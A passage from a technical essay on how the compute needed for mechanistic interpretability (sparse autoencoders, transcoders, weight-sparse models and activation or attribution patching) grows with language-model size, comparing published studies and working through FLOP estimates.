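Most of the decoder's computation is unnecessary, though, because only a hundred or so features are active on a token and an inactive feature contributes zero to every layer it writes to. An ordinary matrix multiplication still processes them all. Sparse kernels are low-level programs for graphics cards that look up the active features and add only those. The encoder has to stay dense because it must calculate every feature to determine which are active. With sparse kernels, the remaining compute is mostly the encoder's, which grows in proportion to the number of layers when features per layer are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels but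 estimate that they could cut a CLT's compute by a factor of up to $L/2$, which is 13 for Gemma 2 2B and 21 for 9B. In that best case, the depth term nearly disappears from the comparison above, and the architectural part of the increase falls from 2.4 to about 1.6.

The savings are smaller in practice. Draye and colleagues found that looking up the active features is slower than dense multiplication when too many are active. The break-even point was around 20 active features for a dictionary with 8 features per dimension, and around 100 for one with 32. In their cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, the number of active features fell below 100 about a third of the way through training, so their library starts with dense multiplication and later switches to looking up active features. *Gemma Scope 2* is inconsistent on whether Google DeepMind's released dictionaries benefited from sparse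 kernels. In the main text, the team credits the kernels with making compute grow roughly in proportion to depth. In an appendix, it reports that extending them to the type of dictionary it released brought no benefit. A few paragraphs later, it says it typically trains multi-layer dictionaries as a type compatible with the kernels and converts them afterwards.

### Hours on a graphics card

Many papers report hours instead of FLOPs, but the hours needed for the same nominal compute can vary with the software and with how fast the data arrives. Ameisen and colleagues' H100-hour figures assume that the card runs at half its maximum speed. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT, with about a million features, on 300 million tokens. The formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 19 hours on one H100 at half speed. The actual run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 card-hours, about seven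 times the estimate. Comparing hours between a company's study of a large model and a university's study of a small one would therefore partly measure differences in engineering.

Published totals also differ in what they include. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an unusually full account, in hours on the H200, a later GPU. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours. Runs and parameter sweeps on a single layer of that model took about 300 hours, sweeps for another type of transcoder took 225 to 350, and evaluation took about 230. The work also used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much compute those took. Another paper might have reported only the all-layer transcoders as its total, but they account for about a seventh of the hours listed. Some of the remaining hours went to separate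 experiments, so not all of them are overhead.

### Cheaper dictionaries

With sparse kernels, the encoder uses the most compute. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced that too by dividing an SAE into smaller "experts" and training a router to send each activation to just one of them. With 16 experts, the encoder does about a sixteenth of the work. At a fixed sparsity, Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same reconstruction error as an ordinary SAE.

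Switch sparse autoencoders need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Only one expert sees each activation, so several experts have to learn the same feature, and up to about 10% of features were near-duplicates. The extra features also need labelling, so analyst hours or payments for automated descriptions may offset some of the saving in compute. Mudide and colleagues ran nearly all of their tests on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), with one layer of Gemma 2 2B as a check. The method also worked less well on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream. The tenfold saving in compute may not hold for a model the size of Haiku.

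Storing numbers with fewer bits also saves memory and time. chanind-goodfire compared eleven schemes on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. With 262,144 features, training with 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimiser state (the running averages that guide each training step) used 45% as much memory as full precision and ran 1.41 times as fast. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them saved more memory. With both changes, a dictionary with over a million features trained on one H100 in a 200-step demonstration. At that speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their million-feature SAEs would take about 35 days.

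On a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, the 8-bit scheme was indistinguishable from full precision. But its reconstruction error was 23 times as high on the tokens that start a sequence, which have unusually large activations and which the team had left out of training. A different rounding method reduced that to about twice as high. The team also found that with one type of SAE, the same settings gave 17 active features per token at full precision and 70 with 8-bit storage, a difference that was not visible in the training loss. Anyone comparing a large model's 8-bit dictionary with a small model's full-precision one would have to check for both problems, since either could look like an effect of model size.

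More efficient methods also make it harder to compare studies from different years. A method that needs a tenth of the compute shifts the whole curve of score against compute to the left. On the invented curves from earlier, a compute budget of 10 gives a score of 0.65 for the small model and 0.60 for the large one. If someone studies the large model two years later with a method ten times as efficient, the same budget is equivalent to 100 with the old method, and the score is 0.75. Both papers would accurately report the same FLOPs, but the large model would look easier to understand. The bias will usually favor larger models, because the models that researchers study later tend to be larger. Researchers can correct for this by also running the newer method on the small model, which takes little compute because the model is small.

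### Paying while the subject model trains

Developers can also spend compute on interpretability when they train the subject model. This compute is easy to overlook if $E$ covers only work done on the finished model.

Madsen and colleagues added their layer of named concepts to each language model before training. They calculate that this layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The list of concepts has a fixed length, so the layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows in proportion to the depth times the square of the width. They trained Steerling-8B, their largest model, with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. If the concept layer's share of the compute is similar to its share of the parameters, the layer took around 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than half the estimate for a CLT on Gemma 2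 9B.

Madsen and colleagues' FLOP formula covers the backbone and the concept layer, but not the labeling of about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. They trained an annotator model to do this labeling. If it had a billion parameters (an assumed figure for illustration), running it over the text would take another 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly as much as the concept layer.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the cost of interpretability doesn't grow with scale. In their standard next-token models, prediction loss fell slightly faster with compute when the concept layer was present (the fitted exponent was −0.070 with the layer and −0.060 without it). They suspect this is partly an artefact, because the concept layer takes up so much of the smallest models that it holds them back. The layer's relative cost also falls because models of every size use the same 33,000 concepts. If larger models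 need more concepts, the relative cost would fall more slowly or not at all.

At the other extreme, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed as many components as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

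These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team would like to build them up to the level of GPT-3. At today's overhead, training one would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, based on GPT-3's original training compute. So far the team has not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it does not expect the method to reach frontier models.

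Like the CLT, a weight-sparse model can be trained once and then reused by other people. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reused the OpenAI team's coding model and found that a substantial fraction of its nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues also report that widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret. The wider model also took more compute to train, because their training procedure calculates gradients for the full matrices, zeros included. Most of that extra compute gave the optimiser more choice about where to put the same number of connections. It is hard to say whether this counts as a larger model or as more effort spent on making it readable, which complicates using the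 result as direct evidence that larger networks can be easier to understand.

### Does the cost grow faster than the model?

In January 2025, the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* said of dictionary methods that it "remains unclear whether relative scaling costs are sub- or supra-linear", because, according to a footnote, nobody had publicly applied them to every part of a model. Since then, SAEs have appeared on every layer of models up to 27 billion parameters from two developers, and Ameisen and colleagues have published compute estimates for CLTs. The arithmetic is now fairly clear, and whether the scaling is sub- or supra-linear depends on what researchers hold constant.

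A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with $L d^2$. Suppose that a model becomes ten times as wide and ten times as deep, and so has 1,000 times as many parameters. With the number of training tokens fixed, the formulas above give:

| Dictionary | What stays constant | Cost grows with | Increase for a model 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on every layer | Features per layer | $L d$ | 100 |
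| SAEs on every layer | Features per dimension | $L d^2$ | 1,000 |
| CLT | Total features | $L d$ | 100 |
| CLT | Features per layer, per dimension | $L^2 d^2$ | 10,000 |
| CLT with ideal sparse kernels | Features per layer, per dimension | $L d^2$ | 1,000 |

The same research programme can therefore take relatively less or more compute as models grow. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs follow the top row, and those in *Qwen-Scope* follow the second, with released sizes that match the prediction. Between the 1.7B model and the 27B model, parameters rise 16-fold and the compute per token needed to train one SAE on every layer rises 14-fold. With a fixed number of features per layer, it would have risen less than sixfold. If researchers also increase the number of tokens with the number of features, as Ameisen and colleagues did, compute rises more steeply with model size in every row that adds features.

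None of these rows holds the quality of the result constant. If a team keeps to 16K features per layer, its compute will grow more slowly than its models, but the features may explain less of each larger model. To compare the compute needed to understand models of different sizes equally well, researchers have to know how many features a larger model needs for its dictionary to be as good as a smaller model's. They can only find that out by training dictionaries of several sizes on models of several sizes.

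## Experiments that vary dictionary size and model size

In 2024, OpenAI researchers varied both dictionary size and model size for *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, from roughly a millionth of its pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. They trained SAEs of several sizes on each model's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the layers. Their SAEs keep the $k$ most active features on each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is exactly $k$ and there is no sparsity penalty to tune. With $k$ fixed at 32, SAEs trained on larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the team added features.

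In this experiment, the large model starts with higher error than the small model, and the ratio of its error to the small model's grows with dictionary size, at least over the range tested (roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features). On the invented curves from earlier, the large model also starts behind but then overtakes the small one. A comparison at equal compute would probably look worse for the large models, because the same number of features takes more compute per token on a wider model. The large models therefore received more compute in this experiment and still had higher error.

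A later experiment on open models had a similar result. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with 32,000 features on 1.28 billion tokens for three Qwen3 models. The SAE explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. But they trained only one SAE per setting, and the variance explained also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, it ranged from 68.1% to 71.3% across three layers, a difference more than half as large as the gap between the two Qwen models.

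Results from different laboratories are less consistent. With 50 active features, the reducible part of GPT-4's error falls in proportion to $n^{-0.181}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so each doubling removes about 12% of it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a similar law to the Gemma Scope SAEs. At the same relative depth in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the exponents were about 0.03 smaller in magnitude than GPT-4's. If model size alone set the exponent, these much smaller models should have had larger ones. However, the Gemma SAEs are of a different type, and Zaher and colleagues fitted most layers without a minimum-error term. Both differences probably lower the exponent, so the comparison within OpenAI's series is better evidence.

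Gao and colleagues also looked at what the features responded to, and most features in their GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen examples. They reported that many random examples still did not fit a single meaning, especially for GPT-4, even though its largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. They thought better techniques and still larger dictionaries might fix this. GPT-4's features also tended to be more complex, such as one concept across several languages or a technical idea like algebraic rings. These were informal impressions, but they are consistent with the reconstruction errors.

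### Is a fixed number of active features fair?

With $k$ at 32, every model has to describe each token with 32 features. If a larger model uses more concepts at once, the limit is tighter for it, and some of its extra error comes from the limit. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues measured how error depends on both numbers and fitted

a formula that simplifies to

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

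The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that more features cannot lower. For a dictionary with 131,072 features, the formula gives:

| Active features | Exponent for $n$ | Floor | Error | Features needed for the same error with 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 131,000 |
| 64 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 530,000 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.4 million |
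| 256 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 14 million |

The largest numbers in the last column are extrapolated well beyond the dictionaries used for the fit. But even the first step, raising $k$ from 32 to 64, reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of features, which would take about ten times the training compute.

A low $k$ also makes the error fall more slowly as features are added. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models, so one explanation is that 32 active features are too few for those models. They report the model-size comparison only for $k=32$, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

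One alternative is to increase $k$, the number of active features per token, with the model's width. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does this for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and concludes that larger models contain more factors for a dictionary to separate. But the larger models had a higher $k$, which may explain some of the difference.

Raising $k$ gives the analyst more to read, because every active feature is another possible node in an attribution graph. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that features became harder to describe with simple token patterns as $k$ rose. They also found that the best single feature picked out a known concept more accurately and that each feature affected fewer output tokens, though both measures stopped improving as $k$ approached the model's width. Fixing $k$ keeps the amount of reading similar across models. Raising it with model width gives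 a larger model a better chance of an accurate reconstruction but adds reading. For a question about analyst hours, fixing $k$ seems more useful.

### How much compute a lower error takes

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-4 to get the lowest error for a given amount of compute. Their results fit

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The negative exponent means that error falls as compute rises: the formula gives 0.41 at a billionth of pretraining compute and 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth.

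The 0.09 is the floor, and only the second term responds to compute. Halving that term takes

$$2^{1/0.084} \approx 3{,}800$$

times as much. Starting from a billionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the first halving needs about four millionths and the second about 1.5%. The third would need 56 times GPT-4's entire pretraining compute. With compute equal to pretraining, the formula still gives an error of 0.15, and that is for a dictionary covering a single layer. Such figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, where the largest budgets were around a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute.

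Gao and colleagues warn against reading too much into this curve and call the approach "arguably unprincipled". The SAEs along it have different numbers of features, so their errors are not directly comparable. Describing an activation involves specifying which 32 features are active, and each doubling of the dictionary adds about 32 bits to that choice. A larger dictionary can therefore describe an activation more precisely even if its features are no more meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature, which would allow perfect reconstruction with one active feature but would not explain anything about the activations.

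Equal error also wouldn't show that two models are equally well understood. A team could match a small model's error on a large model by adding enough features to the large model's dictionary, but the two dictionaries would differ in how much information they use to describe a token.

The team also trained SAEs until their error stopped falling. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. Since compute per token grows with $n$, total compute grows with $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary takes $2^{1.65} \approx 3.1$ times as much compute. With 32 active features, doubling removes about 11% of the reducible error. On GPT-2 small, the token exponent was 0.6, so doubling takes slightly less compute. Gao and colleagues expect the rule to break down for very large dictionaries, because the number of tokens each feature can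 learn from would approach zero.

### What the error floor means

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, since a large enough dictionary can reproduce any activation. They added one because it made the curves fit much better. They hypothesize that activations contain a range of components, from highly structured to completely unstructured. To see how an SAE handles the unstructured end, they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small's real activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Error that falls this slowly can look like a floor over any range of dictionary sizes that researchers have enough compute to test.

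The estimated floor also depends on which formula is fitted. Both formulas describe GPT-4, but the compute formula puts the floor at 0.09, while the formula with $k$ puts it at 0.20 for 32 active features and 0.16 for 512. None of these estimates should be read as the share of GPT-4 that nobody can interpret.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the SAE error for one layer of Gemma 2 9B into error from features that the dictionary lacks, other error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and the remainder, called nonlinear error. A larger dictionary should reduce the first kind. However, Zaher and colleagues point out that nonlinear error in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models stayed roughly constant across a tenfold range of dictionary sizes. At least some of the nonlinear error comes from the method, because using SAEs from earlier parts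 of the model reduced it.

### Measuring a dictionary in pretraining compute

Reconstruction error weights all variance equally, although some of it hardly affects what the model does. Loss recovered instead measures how well the model predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 0% usually corresponds to the model's performance with the activation set to zero. The 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale.

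Gao and colleagues consider such scores misleading, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions and makes even a poor reconstruction look good. They instead estimated that GPT-4, with the SAE inserted at only one layer, predicts as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same dictionary, but the second shows much more clearly how much the dictionary misses. It also helps readers judge whether the part of a frontier model that the dictionary explains would still perform like a frontier model.

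However, the measure is biased against larger models. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a small increase in a large model's loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reducible part of a model's prediction loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, and that it is 1.0 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one. If an SAE raises both by 0.05, the small model performs like one trained with $1.05^{-20} \approx 38\%$ of its compute, and the large model like one trained with $1.10^{-20} \approx 15\%$. The large model looks less well explained, although the SAEs raised both losses by the same amount.

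A good score also doesn't mean that anyone understands the features. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced each feature's activity with the activity predicted by a simple description of the token patterns that trigger it. In the best case, the model then predicted text better than a table of which word tends to follow which, but the replacement still lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better on this test, so the extra features improved the explanations as well as the reconstruction. Richer descriptions than token patterns would probably recover more.

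### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

In the other large experiment of 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and each explained at least 65% of the variance.

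About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest. That left about 12 million live features out of 34 million. In OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, only 7% were dead, so it had more live features despite being half the size. The difference probably comes from the training method, since Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die without their two countermeasures. A study that reports only a dictionary's total number of features may therefore overstate the number of live ones by a factor of three.

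Templeton and colleagues then looked for features that matched particular concepts. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

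Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. For each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had 12 million live features, so a concept named about once in 12 million tokens had roughly a 50% chance of having its own. Templeton and colleagues expect to need around a billion live features to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

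Reaching that number would require about 83 times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute would then grow with the square of the number of features, by a factor of roughly 7,000. With the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the factor would be about 1,500. Both calculations assume that the share of dead features stays the same.

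Sonnet's largest dictionary is incomplete. The model can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the middle layer, and they expect that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. They call this untenable and conclude that the field needs far more efficient methods. They have no estimate of the total number of features, so their comparison with training compute is a judgement rather than a measurement.

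It isn't clear how the compute needed to interpret a model changes with its size. The frequency rule comes from one model, and the number of features needed to capture a given concept may depend mainly on how rare the concept is in text. If so, a larger model would take more compute to cover because it represents more rare concepts. Dictionaries of similar size might be enough to find the common concepts in a small and a large model, but a complete list would require a much larger dictionary for the large one.

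Two details limit the rule. First, the SAE's training text resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment can't show whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the SAE's text or in Sonnet's. If it depends on the SAE's text, researchers could find rare features with less compute by training the SAE on documents about the relevant subject. Second, a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City.

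### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary also divides concepts more finely. In the same model, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco with their smallest dictionary, two related ones with the middle dictionary and eleven with the largest, covering more specific aspects of the city. Besides splitting existing features, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

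The number and specificity of features are poor measures for comparing models unless the dictionaries match. Suppose a team trains a dictionary of one million features on a small model and one of 34 million on a large model, and finds finer concepts in the large model. It would also have found finer concepts in the larger dictionary if it had trained both on the large model. Larger dictionaries also add to the analyst's work because they split concepts into several features. To explain how a model uses the idea of San Francisco, an analyst might have one feature to label in a smaller dictionary but eleven to label and group in a larger one.

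Counting only features that remain when the dictionary changes could reduce the problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently well-behaved data, a dictionary that is too small approximately recovers some of the model's basic features, and that larger ones recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent. It predicts that some features in a small SAE will appear in every larger one. Comparing two models by these persistent features would remove some of the effect of dictionary size, but it would also leave out features that only the largest dictionaries can find.

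### Can a larger dictionary be a waste?

Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs with more features can represent rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how adding features could fail to do this. Some concepts may need more than one direction, and the possible values of such a concept form a curve or surface called a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that dozens of features could share it, each covering a short arc. Each extra feature reduced the loss a little, so an SAE might keep using extra features on common manifolds and never represent the rare concepts.

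They treat training as a way of distributing $N$ dictionary features among the model's real ones, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often real feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is how many dictionary features it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. If every real feature is a single direction, one dictionary feature is enough for each, and the SAE adds them in order of frequency.

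Suppose instead that frequencies fall in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each manifold falls in proportion to $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of real features found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only in proportion to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, doubling the dictionary finds about 62% more features instead of 100% more. In one simulation, so much of the dictionary went to a single manifold that a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million real ones.

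Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models, and their evidence suggests it may not. The problem appeared on hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength. When strength also varied, as it does in real activations, the SAEs stopped adding features at about two per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many features that point in nearly the same direction, but there were few in the Gemma Scope SAEs they checked. If the problem does occur, the manifold is part of the model, but the wasted features come from the method, because a dictionary that could store a whole circle as one unit would not waste them.

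The shape of the activations seems to matter in real models too. Zaher and colleagues examined 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in locally and how strongly they curve. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error fell as dictionary size grew. The two measures together also predicted this rate better than depth did in blocks of layers left out of the fit.

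Curvature and dimension are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues made 150 artificial datasets to vary them separately. For most of these, dimension was the main influence on how fast error fell with dictionary size, and curvature was the main influence on the error left at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly, because a sum of a few straight directions stays in a flat space and misses a curved surface by an amount that grows with the curvature.

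This limit depends on both the model and the method, because the error arises when SAEs use straight directions to represent curved activations. It may not be permanent. Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries did not all have the same amount of training, only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. Their results make comparisons based on one layer per model, including OpenAI's, less reliable, because two models' activations might have different shapes at the chosen depth, making the models differ more there than at other layers.

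### More data, or more passes over it

Extra compute can also go towards training on more tokens. Koriagin and colleagues reused stored activations so that they could vary the number of different activations an SAE sees separately from the number of training steps. In 96 training runs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, the explained variance rose quickly with the number of different activations and then levelled off. At the largest budget, 1.28 billion tokens, an SAE with 16,000 features needed only 20 to 40 million different activations, while one with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million.

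Reusing activations changes the comparison between small and large models, because the subject model only has to run to produce the distinct activations. At the lower ends of these ranges, a team would run it on between an eighth and a sixty-fourth as many tokens. Training the SAE would take the same compute as before. If collecting activations takes most of the compute, reuse saves more on a large model than on a small one.

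The plateau mostly reflects the method, since it rises with dictionary size. At the largest budget, explained variance rose from 65.3% with 16,000 features to 72.0% with 128,000. The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to the runs has a ceiling of 76.0% for unlimited features and data, but that ceiling applies to SAEs with 32 active features. On the same layer, a different type of SAE exceeded it by allowing more active features, reaching 76.3% with about 100 active features and a dictionary of only 32,000.

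Explained variance can also plateau while concepts are still missing. If activations were independent, the chance that a collection of $U$ of them contains no example of a concept with frequency $p$ would be $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a collection of 160 million activations has an 85% chance of containing no examples, and training on the same collection again can't supply them. Such a concept contributes so little to the average variance that missing it would hardly change the score. A team that stops at the plateau could therefore miss the rare features that Templeton and colleagues were looking for.

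### Counting features in a network with a known task

The toy networks of Bereska and colleagues help separate the model's contribution to the feature count from the method's, because their task is known. Each network had to compute whether each of three groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which limited how many meaningful features it could have. Under a weak sparsity penalty, the feature count was still growing when the dictionary reached 16 times the network's width. The network had no more features to find, so the method must have produced the extra ones by splitting. A very strong penalty suppressed features altogether. The plateau in feature count under moderate penalties therefore gives some information about the network, but only within that range of penalties.

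Nobody has an equivalent limit for a language model. When a larger dictionary finds more features in Sonnet or GPT-4, some are concepts that the smaller dictionary missed, like the earthquake group, and others are finer divisions of concepts it already had. Researchers have to inspect the features to tell which is which, and inspecting millions of them would take far more reading than any team has done by hand.

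## Circuit studies in small and large models

Circuit studies need far less reading because researchers pick one behaviour and look only for the parts of the model that produce it. But finding those parts takes compute, and with the most direct method, the compute needed grows much faster than the model.

### Testing components one at a time

The direct method is activation patching, which Nanda illustrates in *Attribution Patching* with two prompts. The first, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", should continue with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the activations from the first. They then rerun the second prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved value, and measure how far the prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary". If it moves a long way, the component carries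 information about who receives the bag. This method doesn't detect anything that works the same way on both prompts, including whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

The components are usually MLPs and attention heads. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head copies different information from earlier tokens. Every test takes its own forward pass. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so testing all 144 heads and 12 MLPs takes 156 passes per pair of prompts. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs in its 80 layers, which makes 5,200 passes. Each pass also takes about 600 times as much compute per token, since GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters by OpenAI's original count (later counts put it at 124 million). Testing every component therefore takes

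$$\frac{70 \times 10^9}{117 \times 10^6} \times \frac{5{,}200}{156} \approx 598 \times 33 \approx 20{,}000$$

times as much compute per token on Chinchilla.

That is still feasible. For 128 pairs of 100-token prompts, it takes about one second on an H100 at half speed for GPT-2 small, and about five card-hours for Chinchilla. Testing smaller parts takes far more compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them once would take about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly two-thirds of the 5.9 × 10²³ or so used to pretrain the whole model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

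The compute needed for testing grows steeply even for whole heads. A model that is ten times as wide and ten times as deep, with heads of the same size, has 1,000 times as many parameters and 100 times as many heads. Testing every head therefore takes 100,000 times as much compute per token. The steepest increase for training a dictionary on such a model was 10,000-fold.

### Estimating every effect at once

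Attribution patching replaces these tests with an estimate. Suppose that $a$ is a component's activation, $a'$ is the value that researchers would swap in, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The estimated effect of the swap is

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Attribution patching gets the derivative for every component from one backward pass, so testing them all takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or roughly the compute of four forward passes, whatever the size of the model. Nanda calculated that testing every head in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much compute with ordinary patching.

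The formula is a linear approximation around the model's current state, so it works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked decently for the output of a single head but badly for the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which it misses important components.

In the first case, attention is saturated. A head converts each earlier token's matching score into a share of attention, and the curve is nearly flat when that share is close to 0 or 1. If a head gives one token 99.9% of its attention at a score of 7, and a swap lowers the score to −3, the actual share falls to about 5%. But the slope at 7 is so small that the formula predicts a fall of less than one percentage point.

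In the second case, two effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the correct answer's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. If the formula overestimates the reduction by 11%, the estimated effect is only 0.001, and the component is left off the list.

Kramár and colleagues fix the saturation problem by recalculating the attention shares exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For the cancellation problem, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the results. This second fix brings back some of the growth with model size, because a deeper model needs more backward passes. In forward passes per prompt pair, counting a backward pass as two, the methods compare like this:

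| Method | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Compute per token, Chinchilla relative to GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every head and MLP | 156 | 5,200 | 20,000 |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 4 | 600 |
| Attribution patching with both fixes | about 30 | about 166 | 3,300 |

Researchers usually then actually patch the top candidates. This reveals components that the estimate wrongly included, but not those it wrongly left out. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. On Pythia models (an open family from EleutherAI) with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and the fixes helped further. They tested only a few sets of prompts, some with only a single pair, because they had to patch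 every component to know the right answer. This check takes the most compute on large models, where researchers most need the shortcut.

The choice of method could bias a comparison across model sizes. If one team patches every component of a small model and another uses plain gradients on a large one, any components the gradients miss would make the large model's circuit look smaller and simpler than it is.

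The reduction in compute is even larger when the components are dictionary features, since thousands can be active on one prompt. Chen and colleagues' 2026 pruning method, for example, uses over 1,300 times less compute than testing each feature separately. Differences in search compute between small and large models now matter less than they did in 2023, but someone still has to interpret the search results.

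### Old tools on a 70-billion-parameter model

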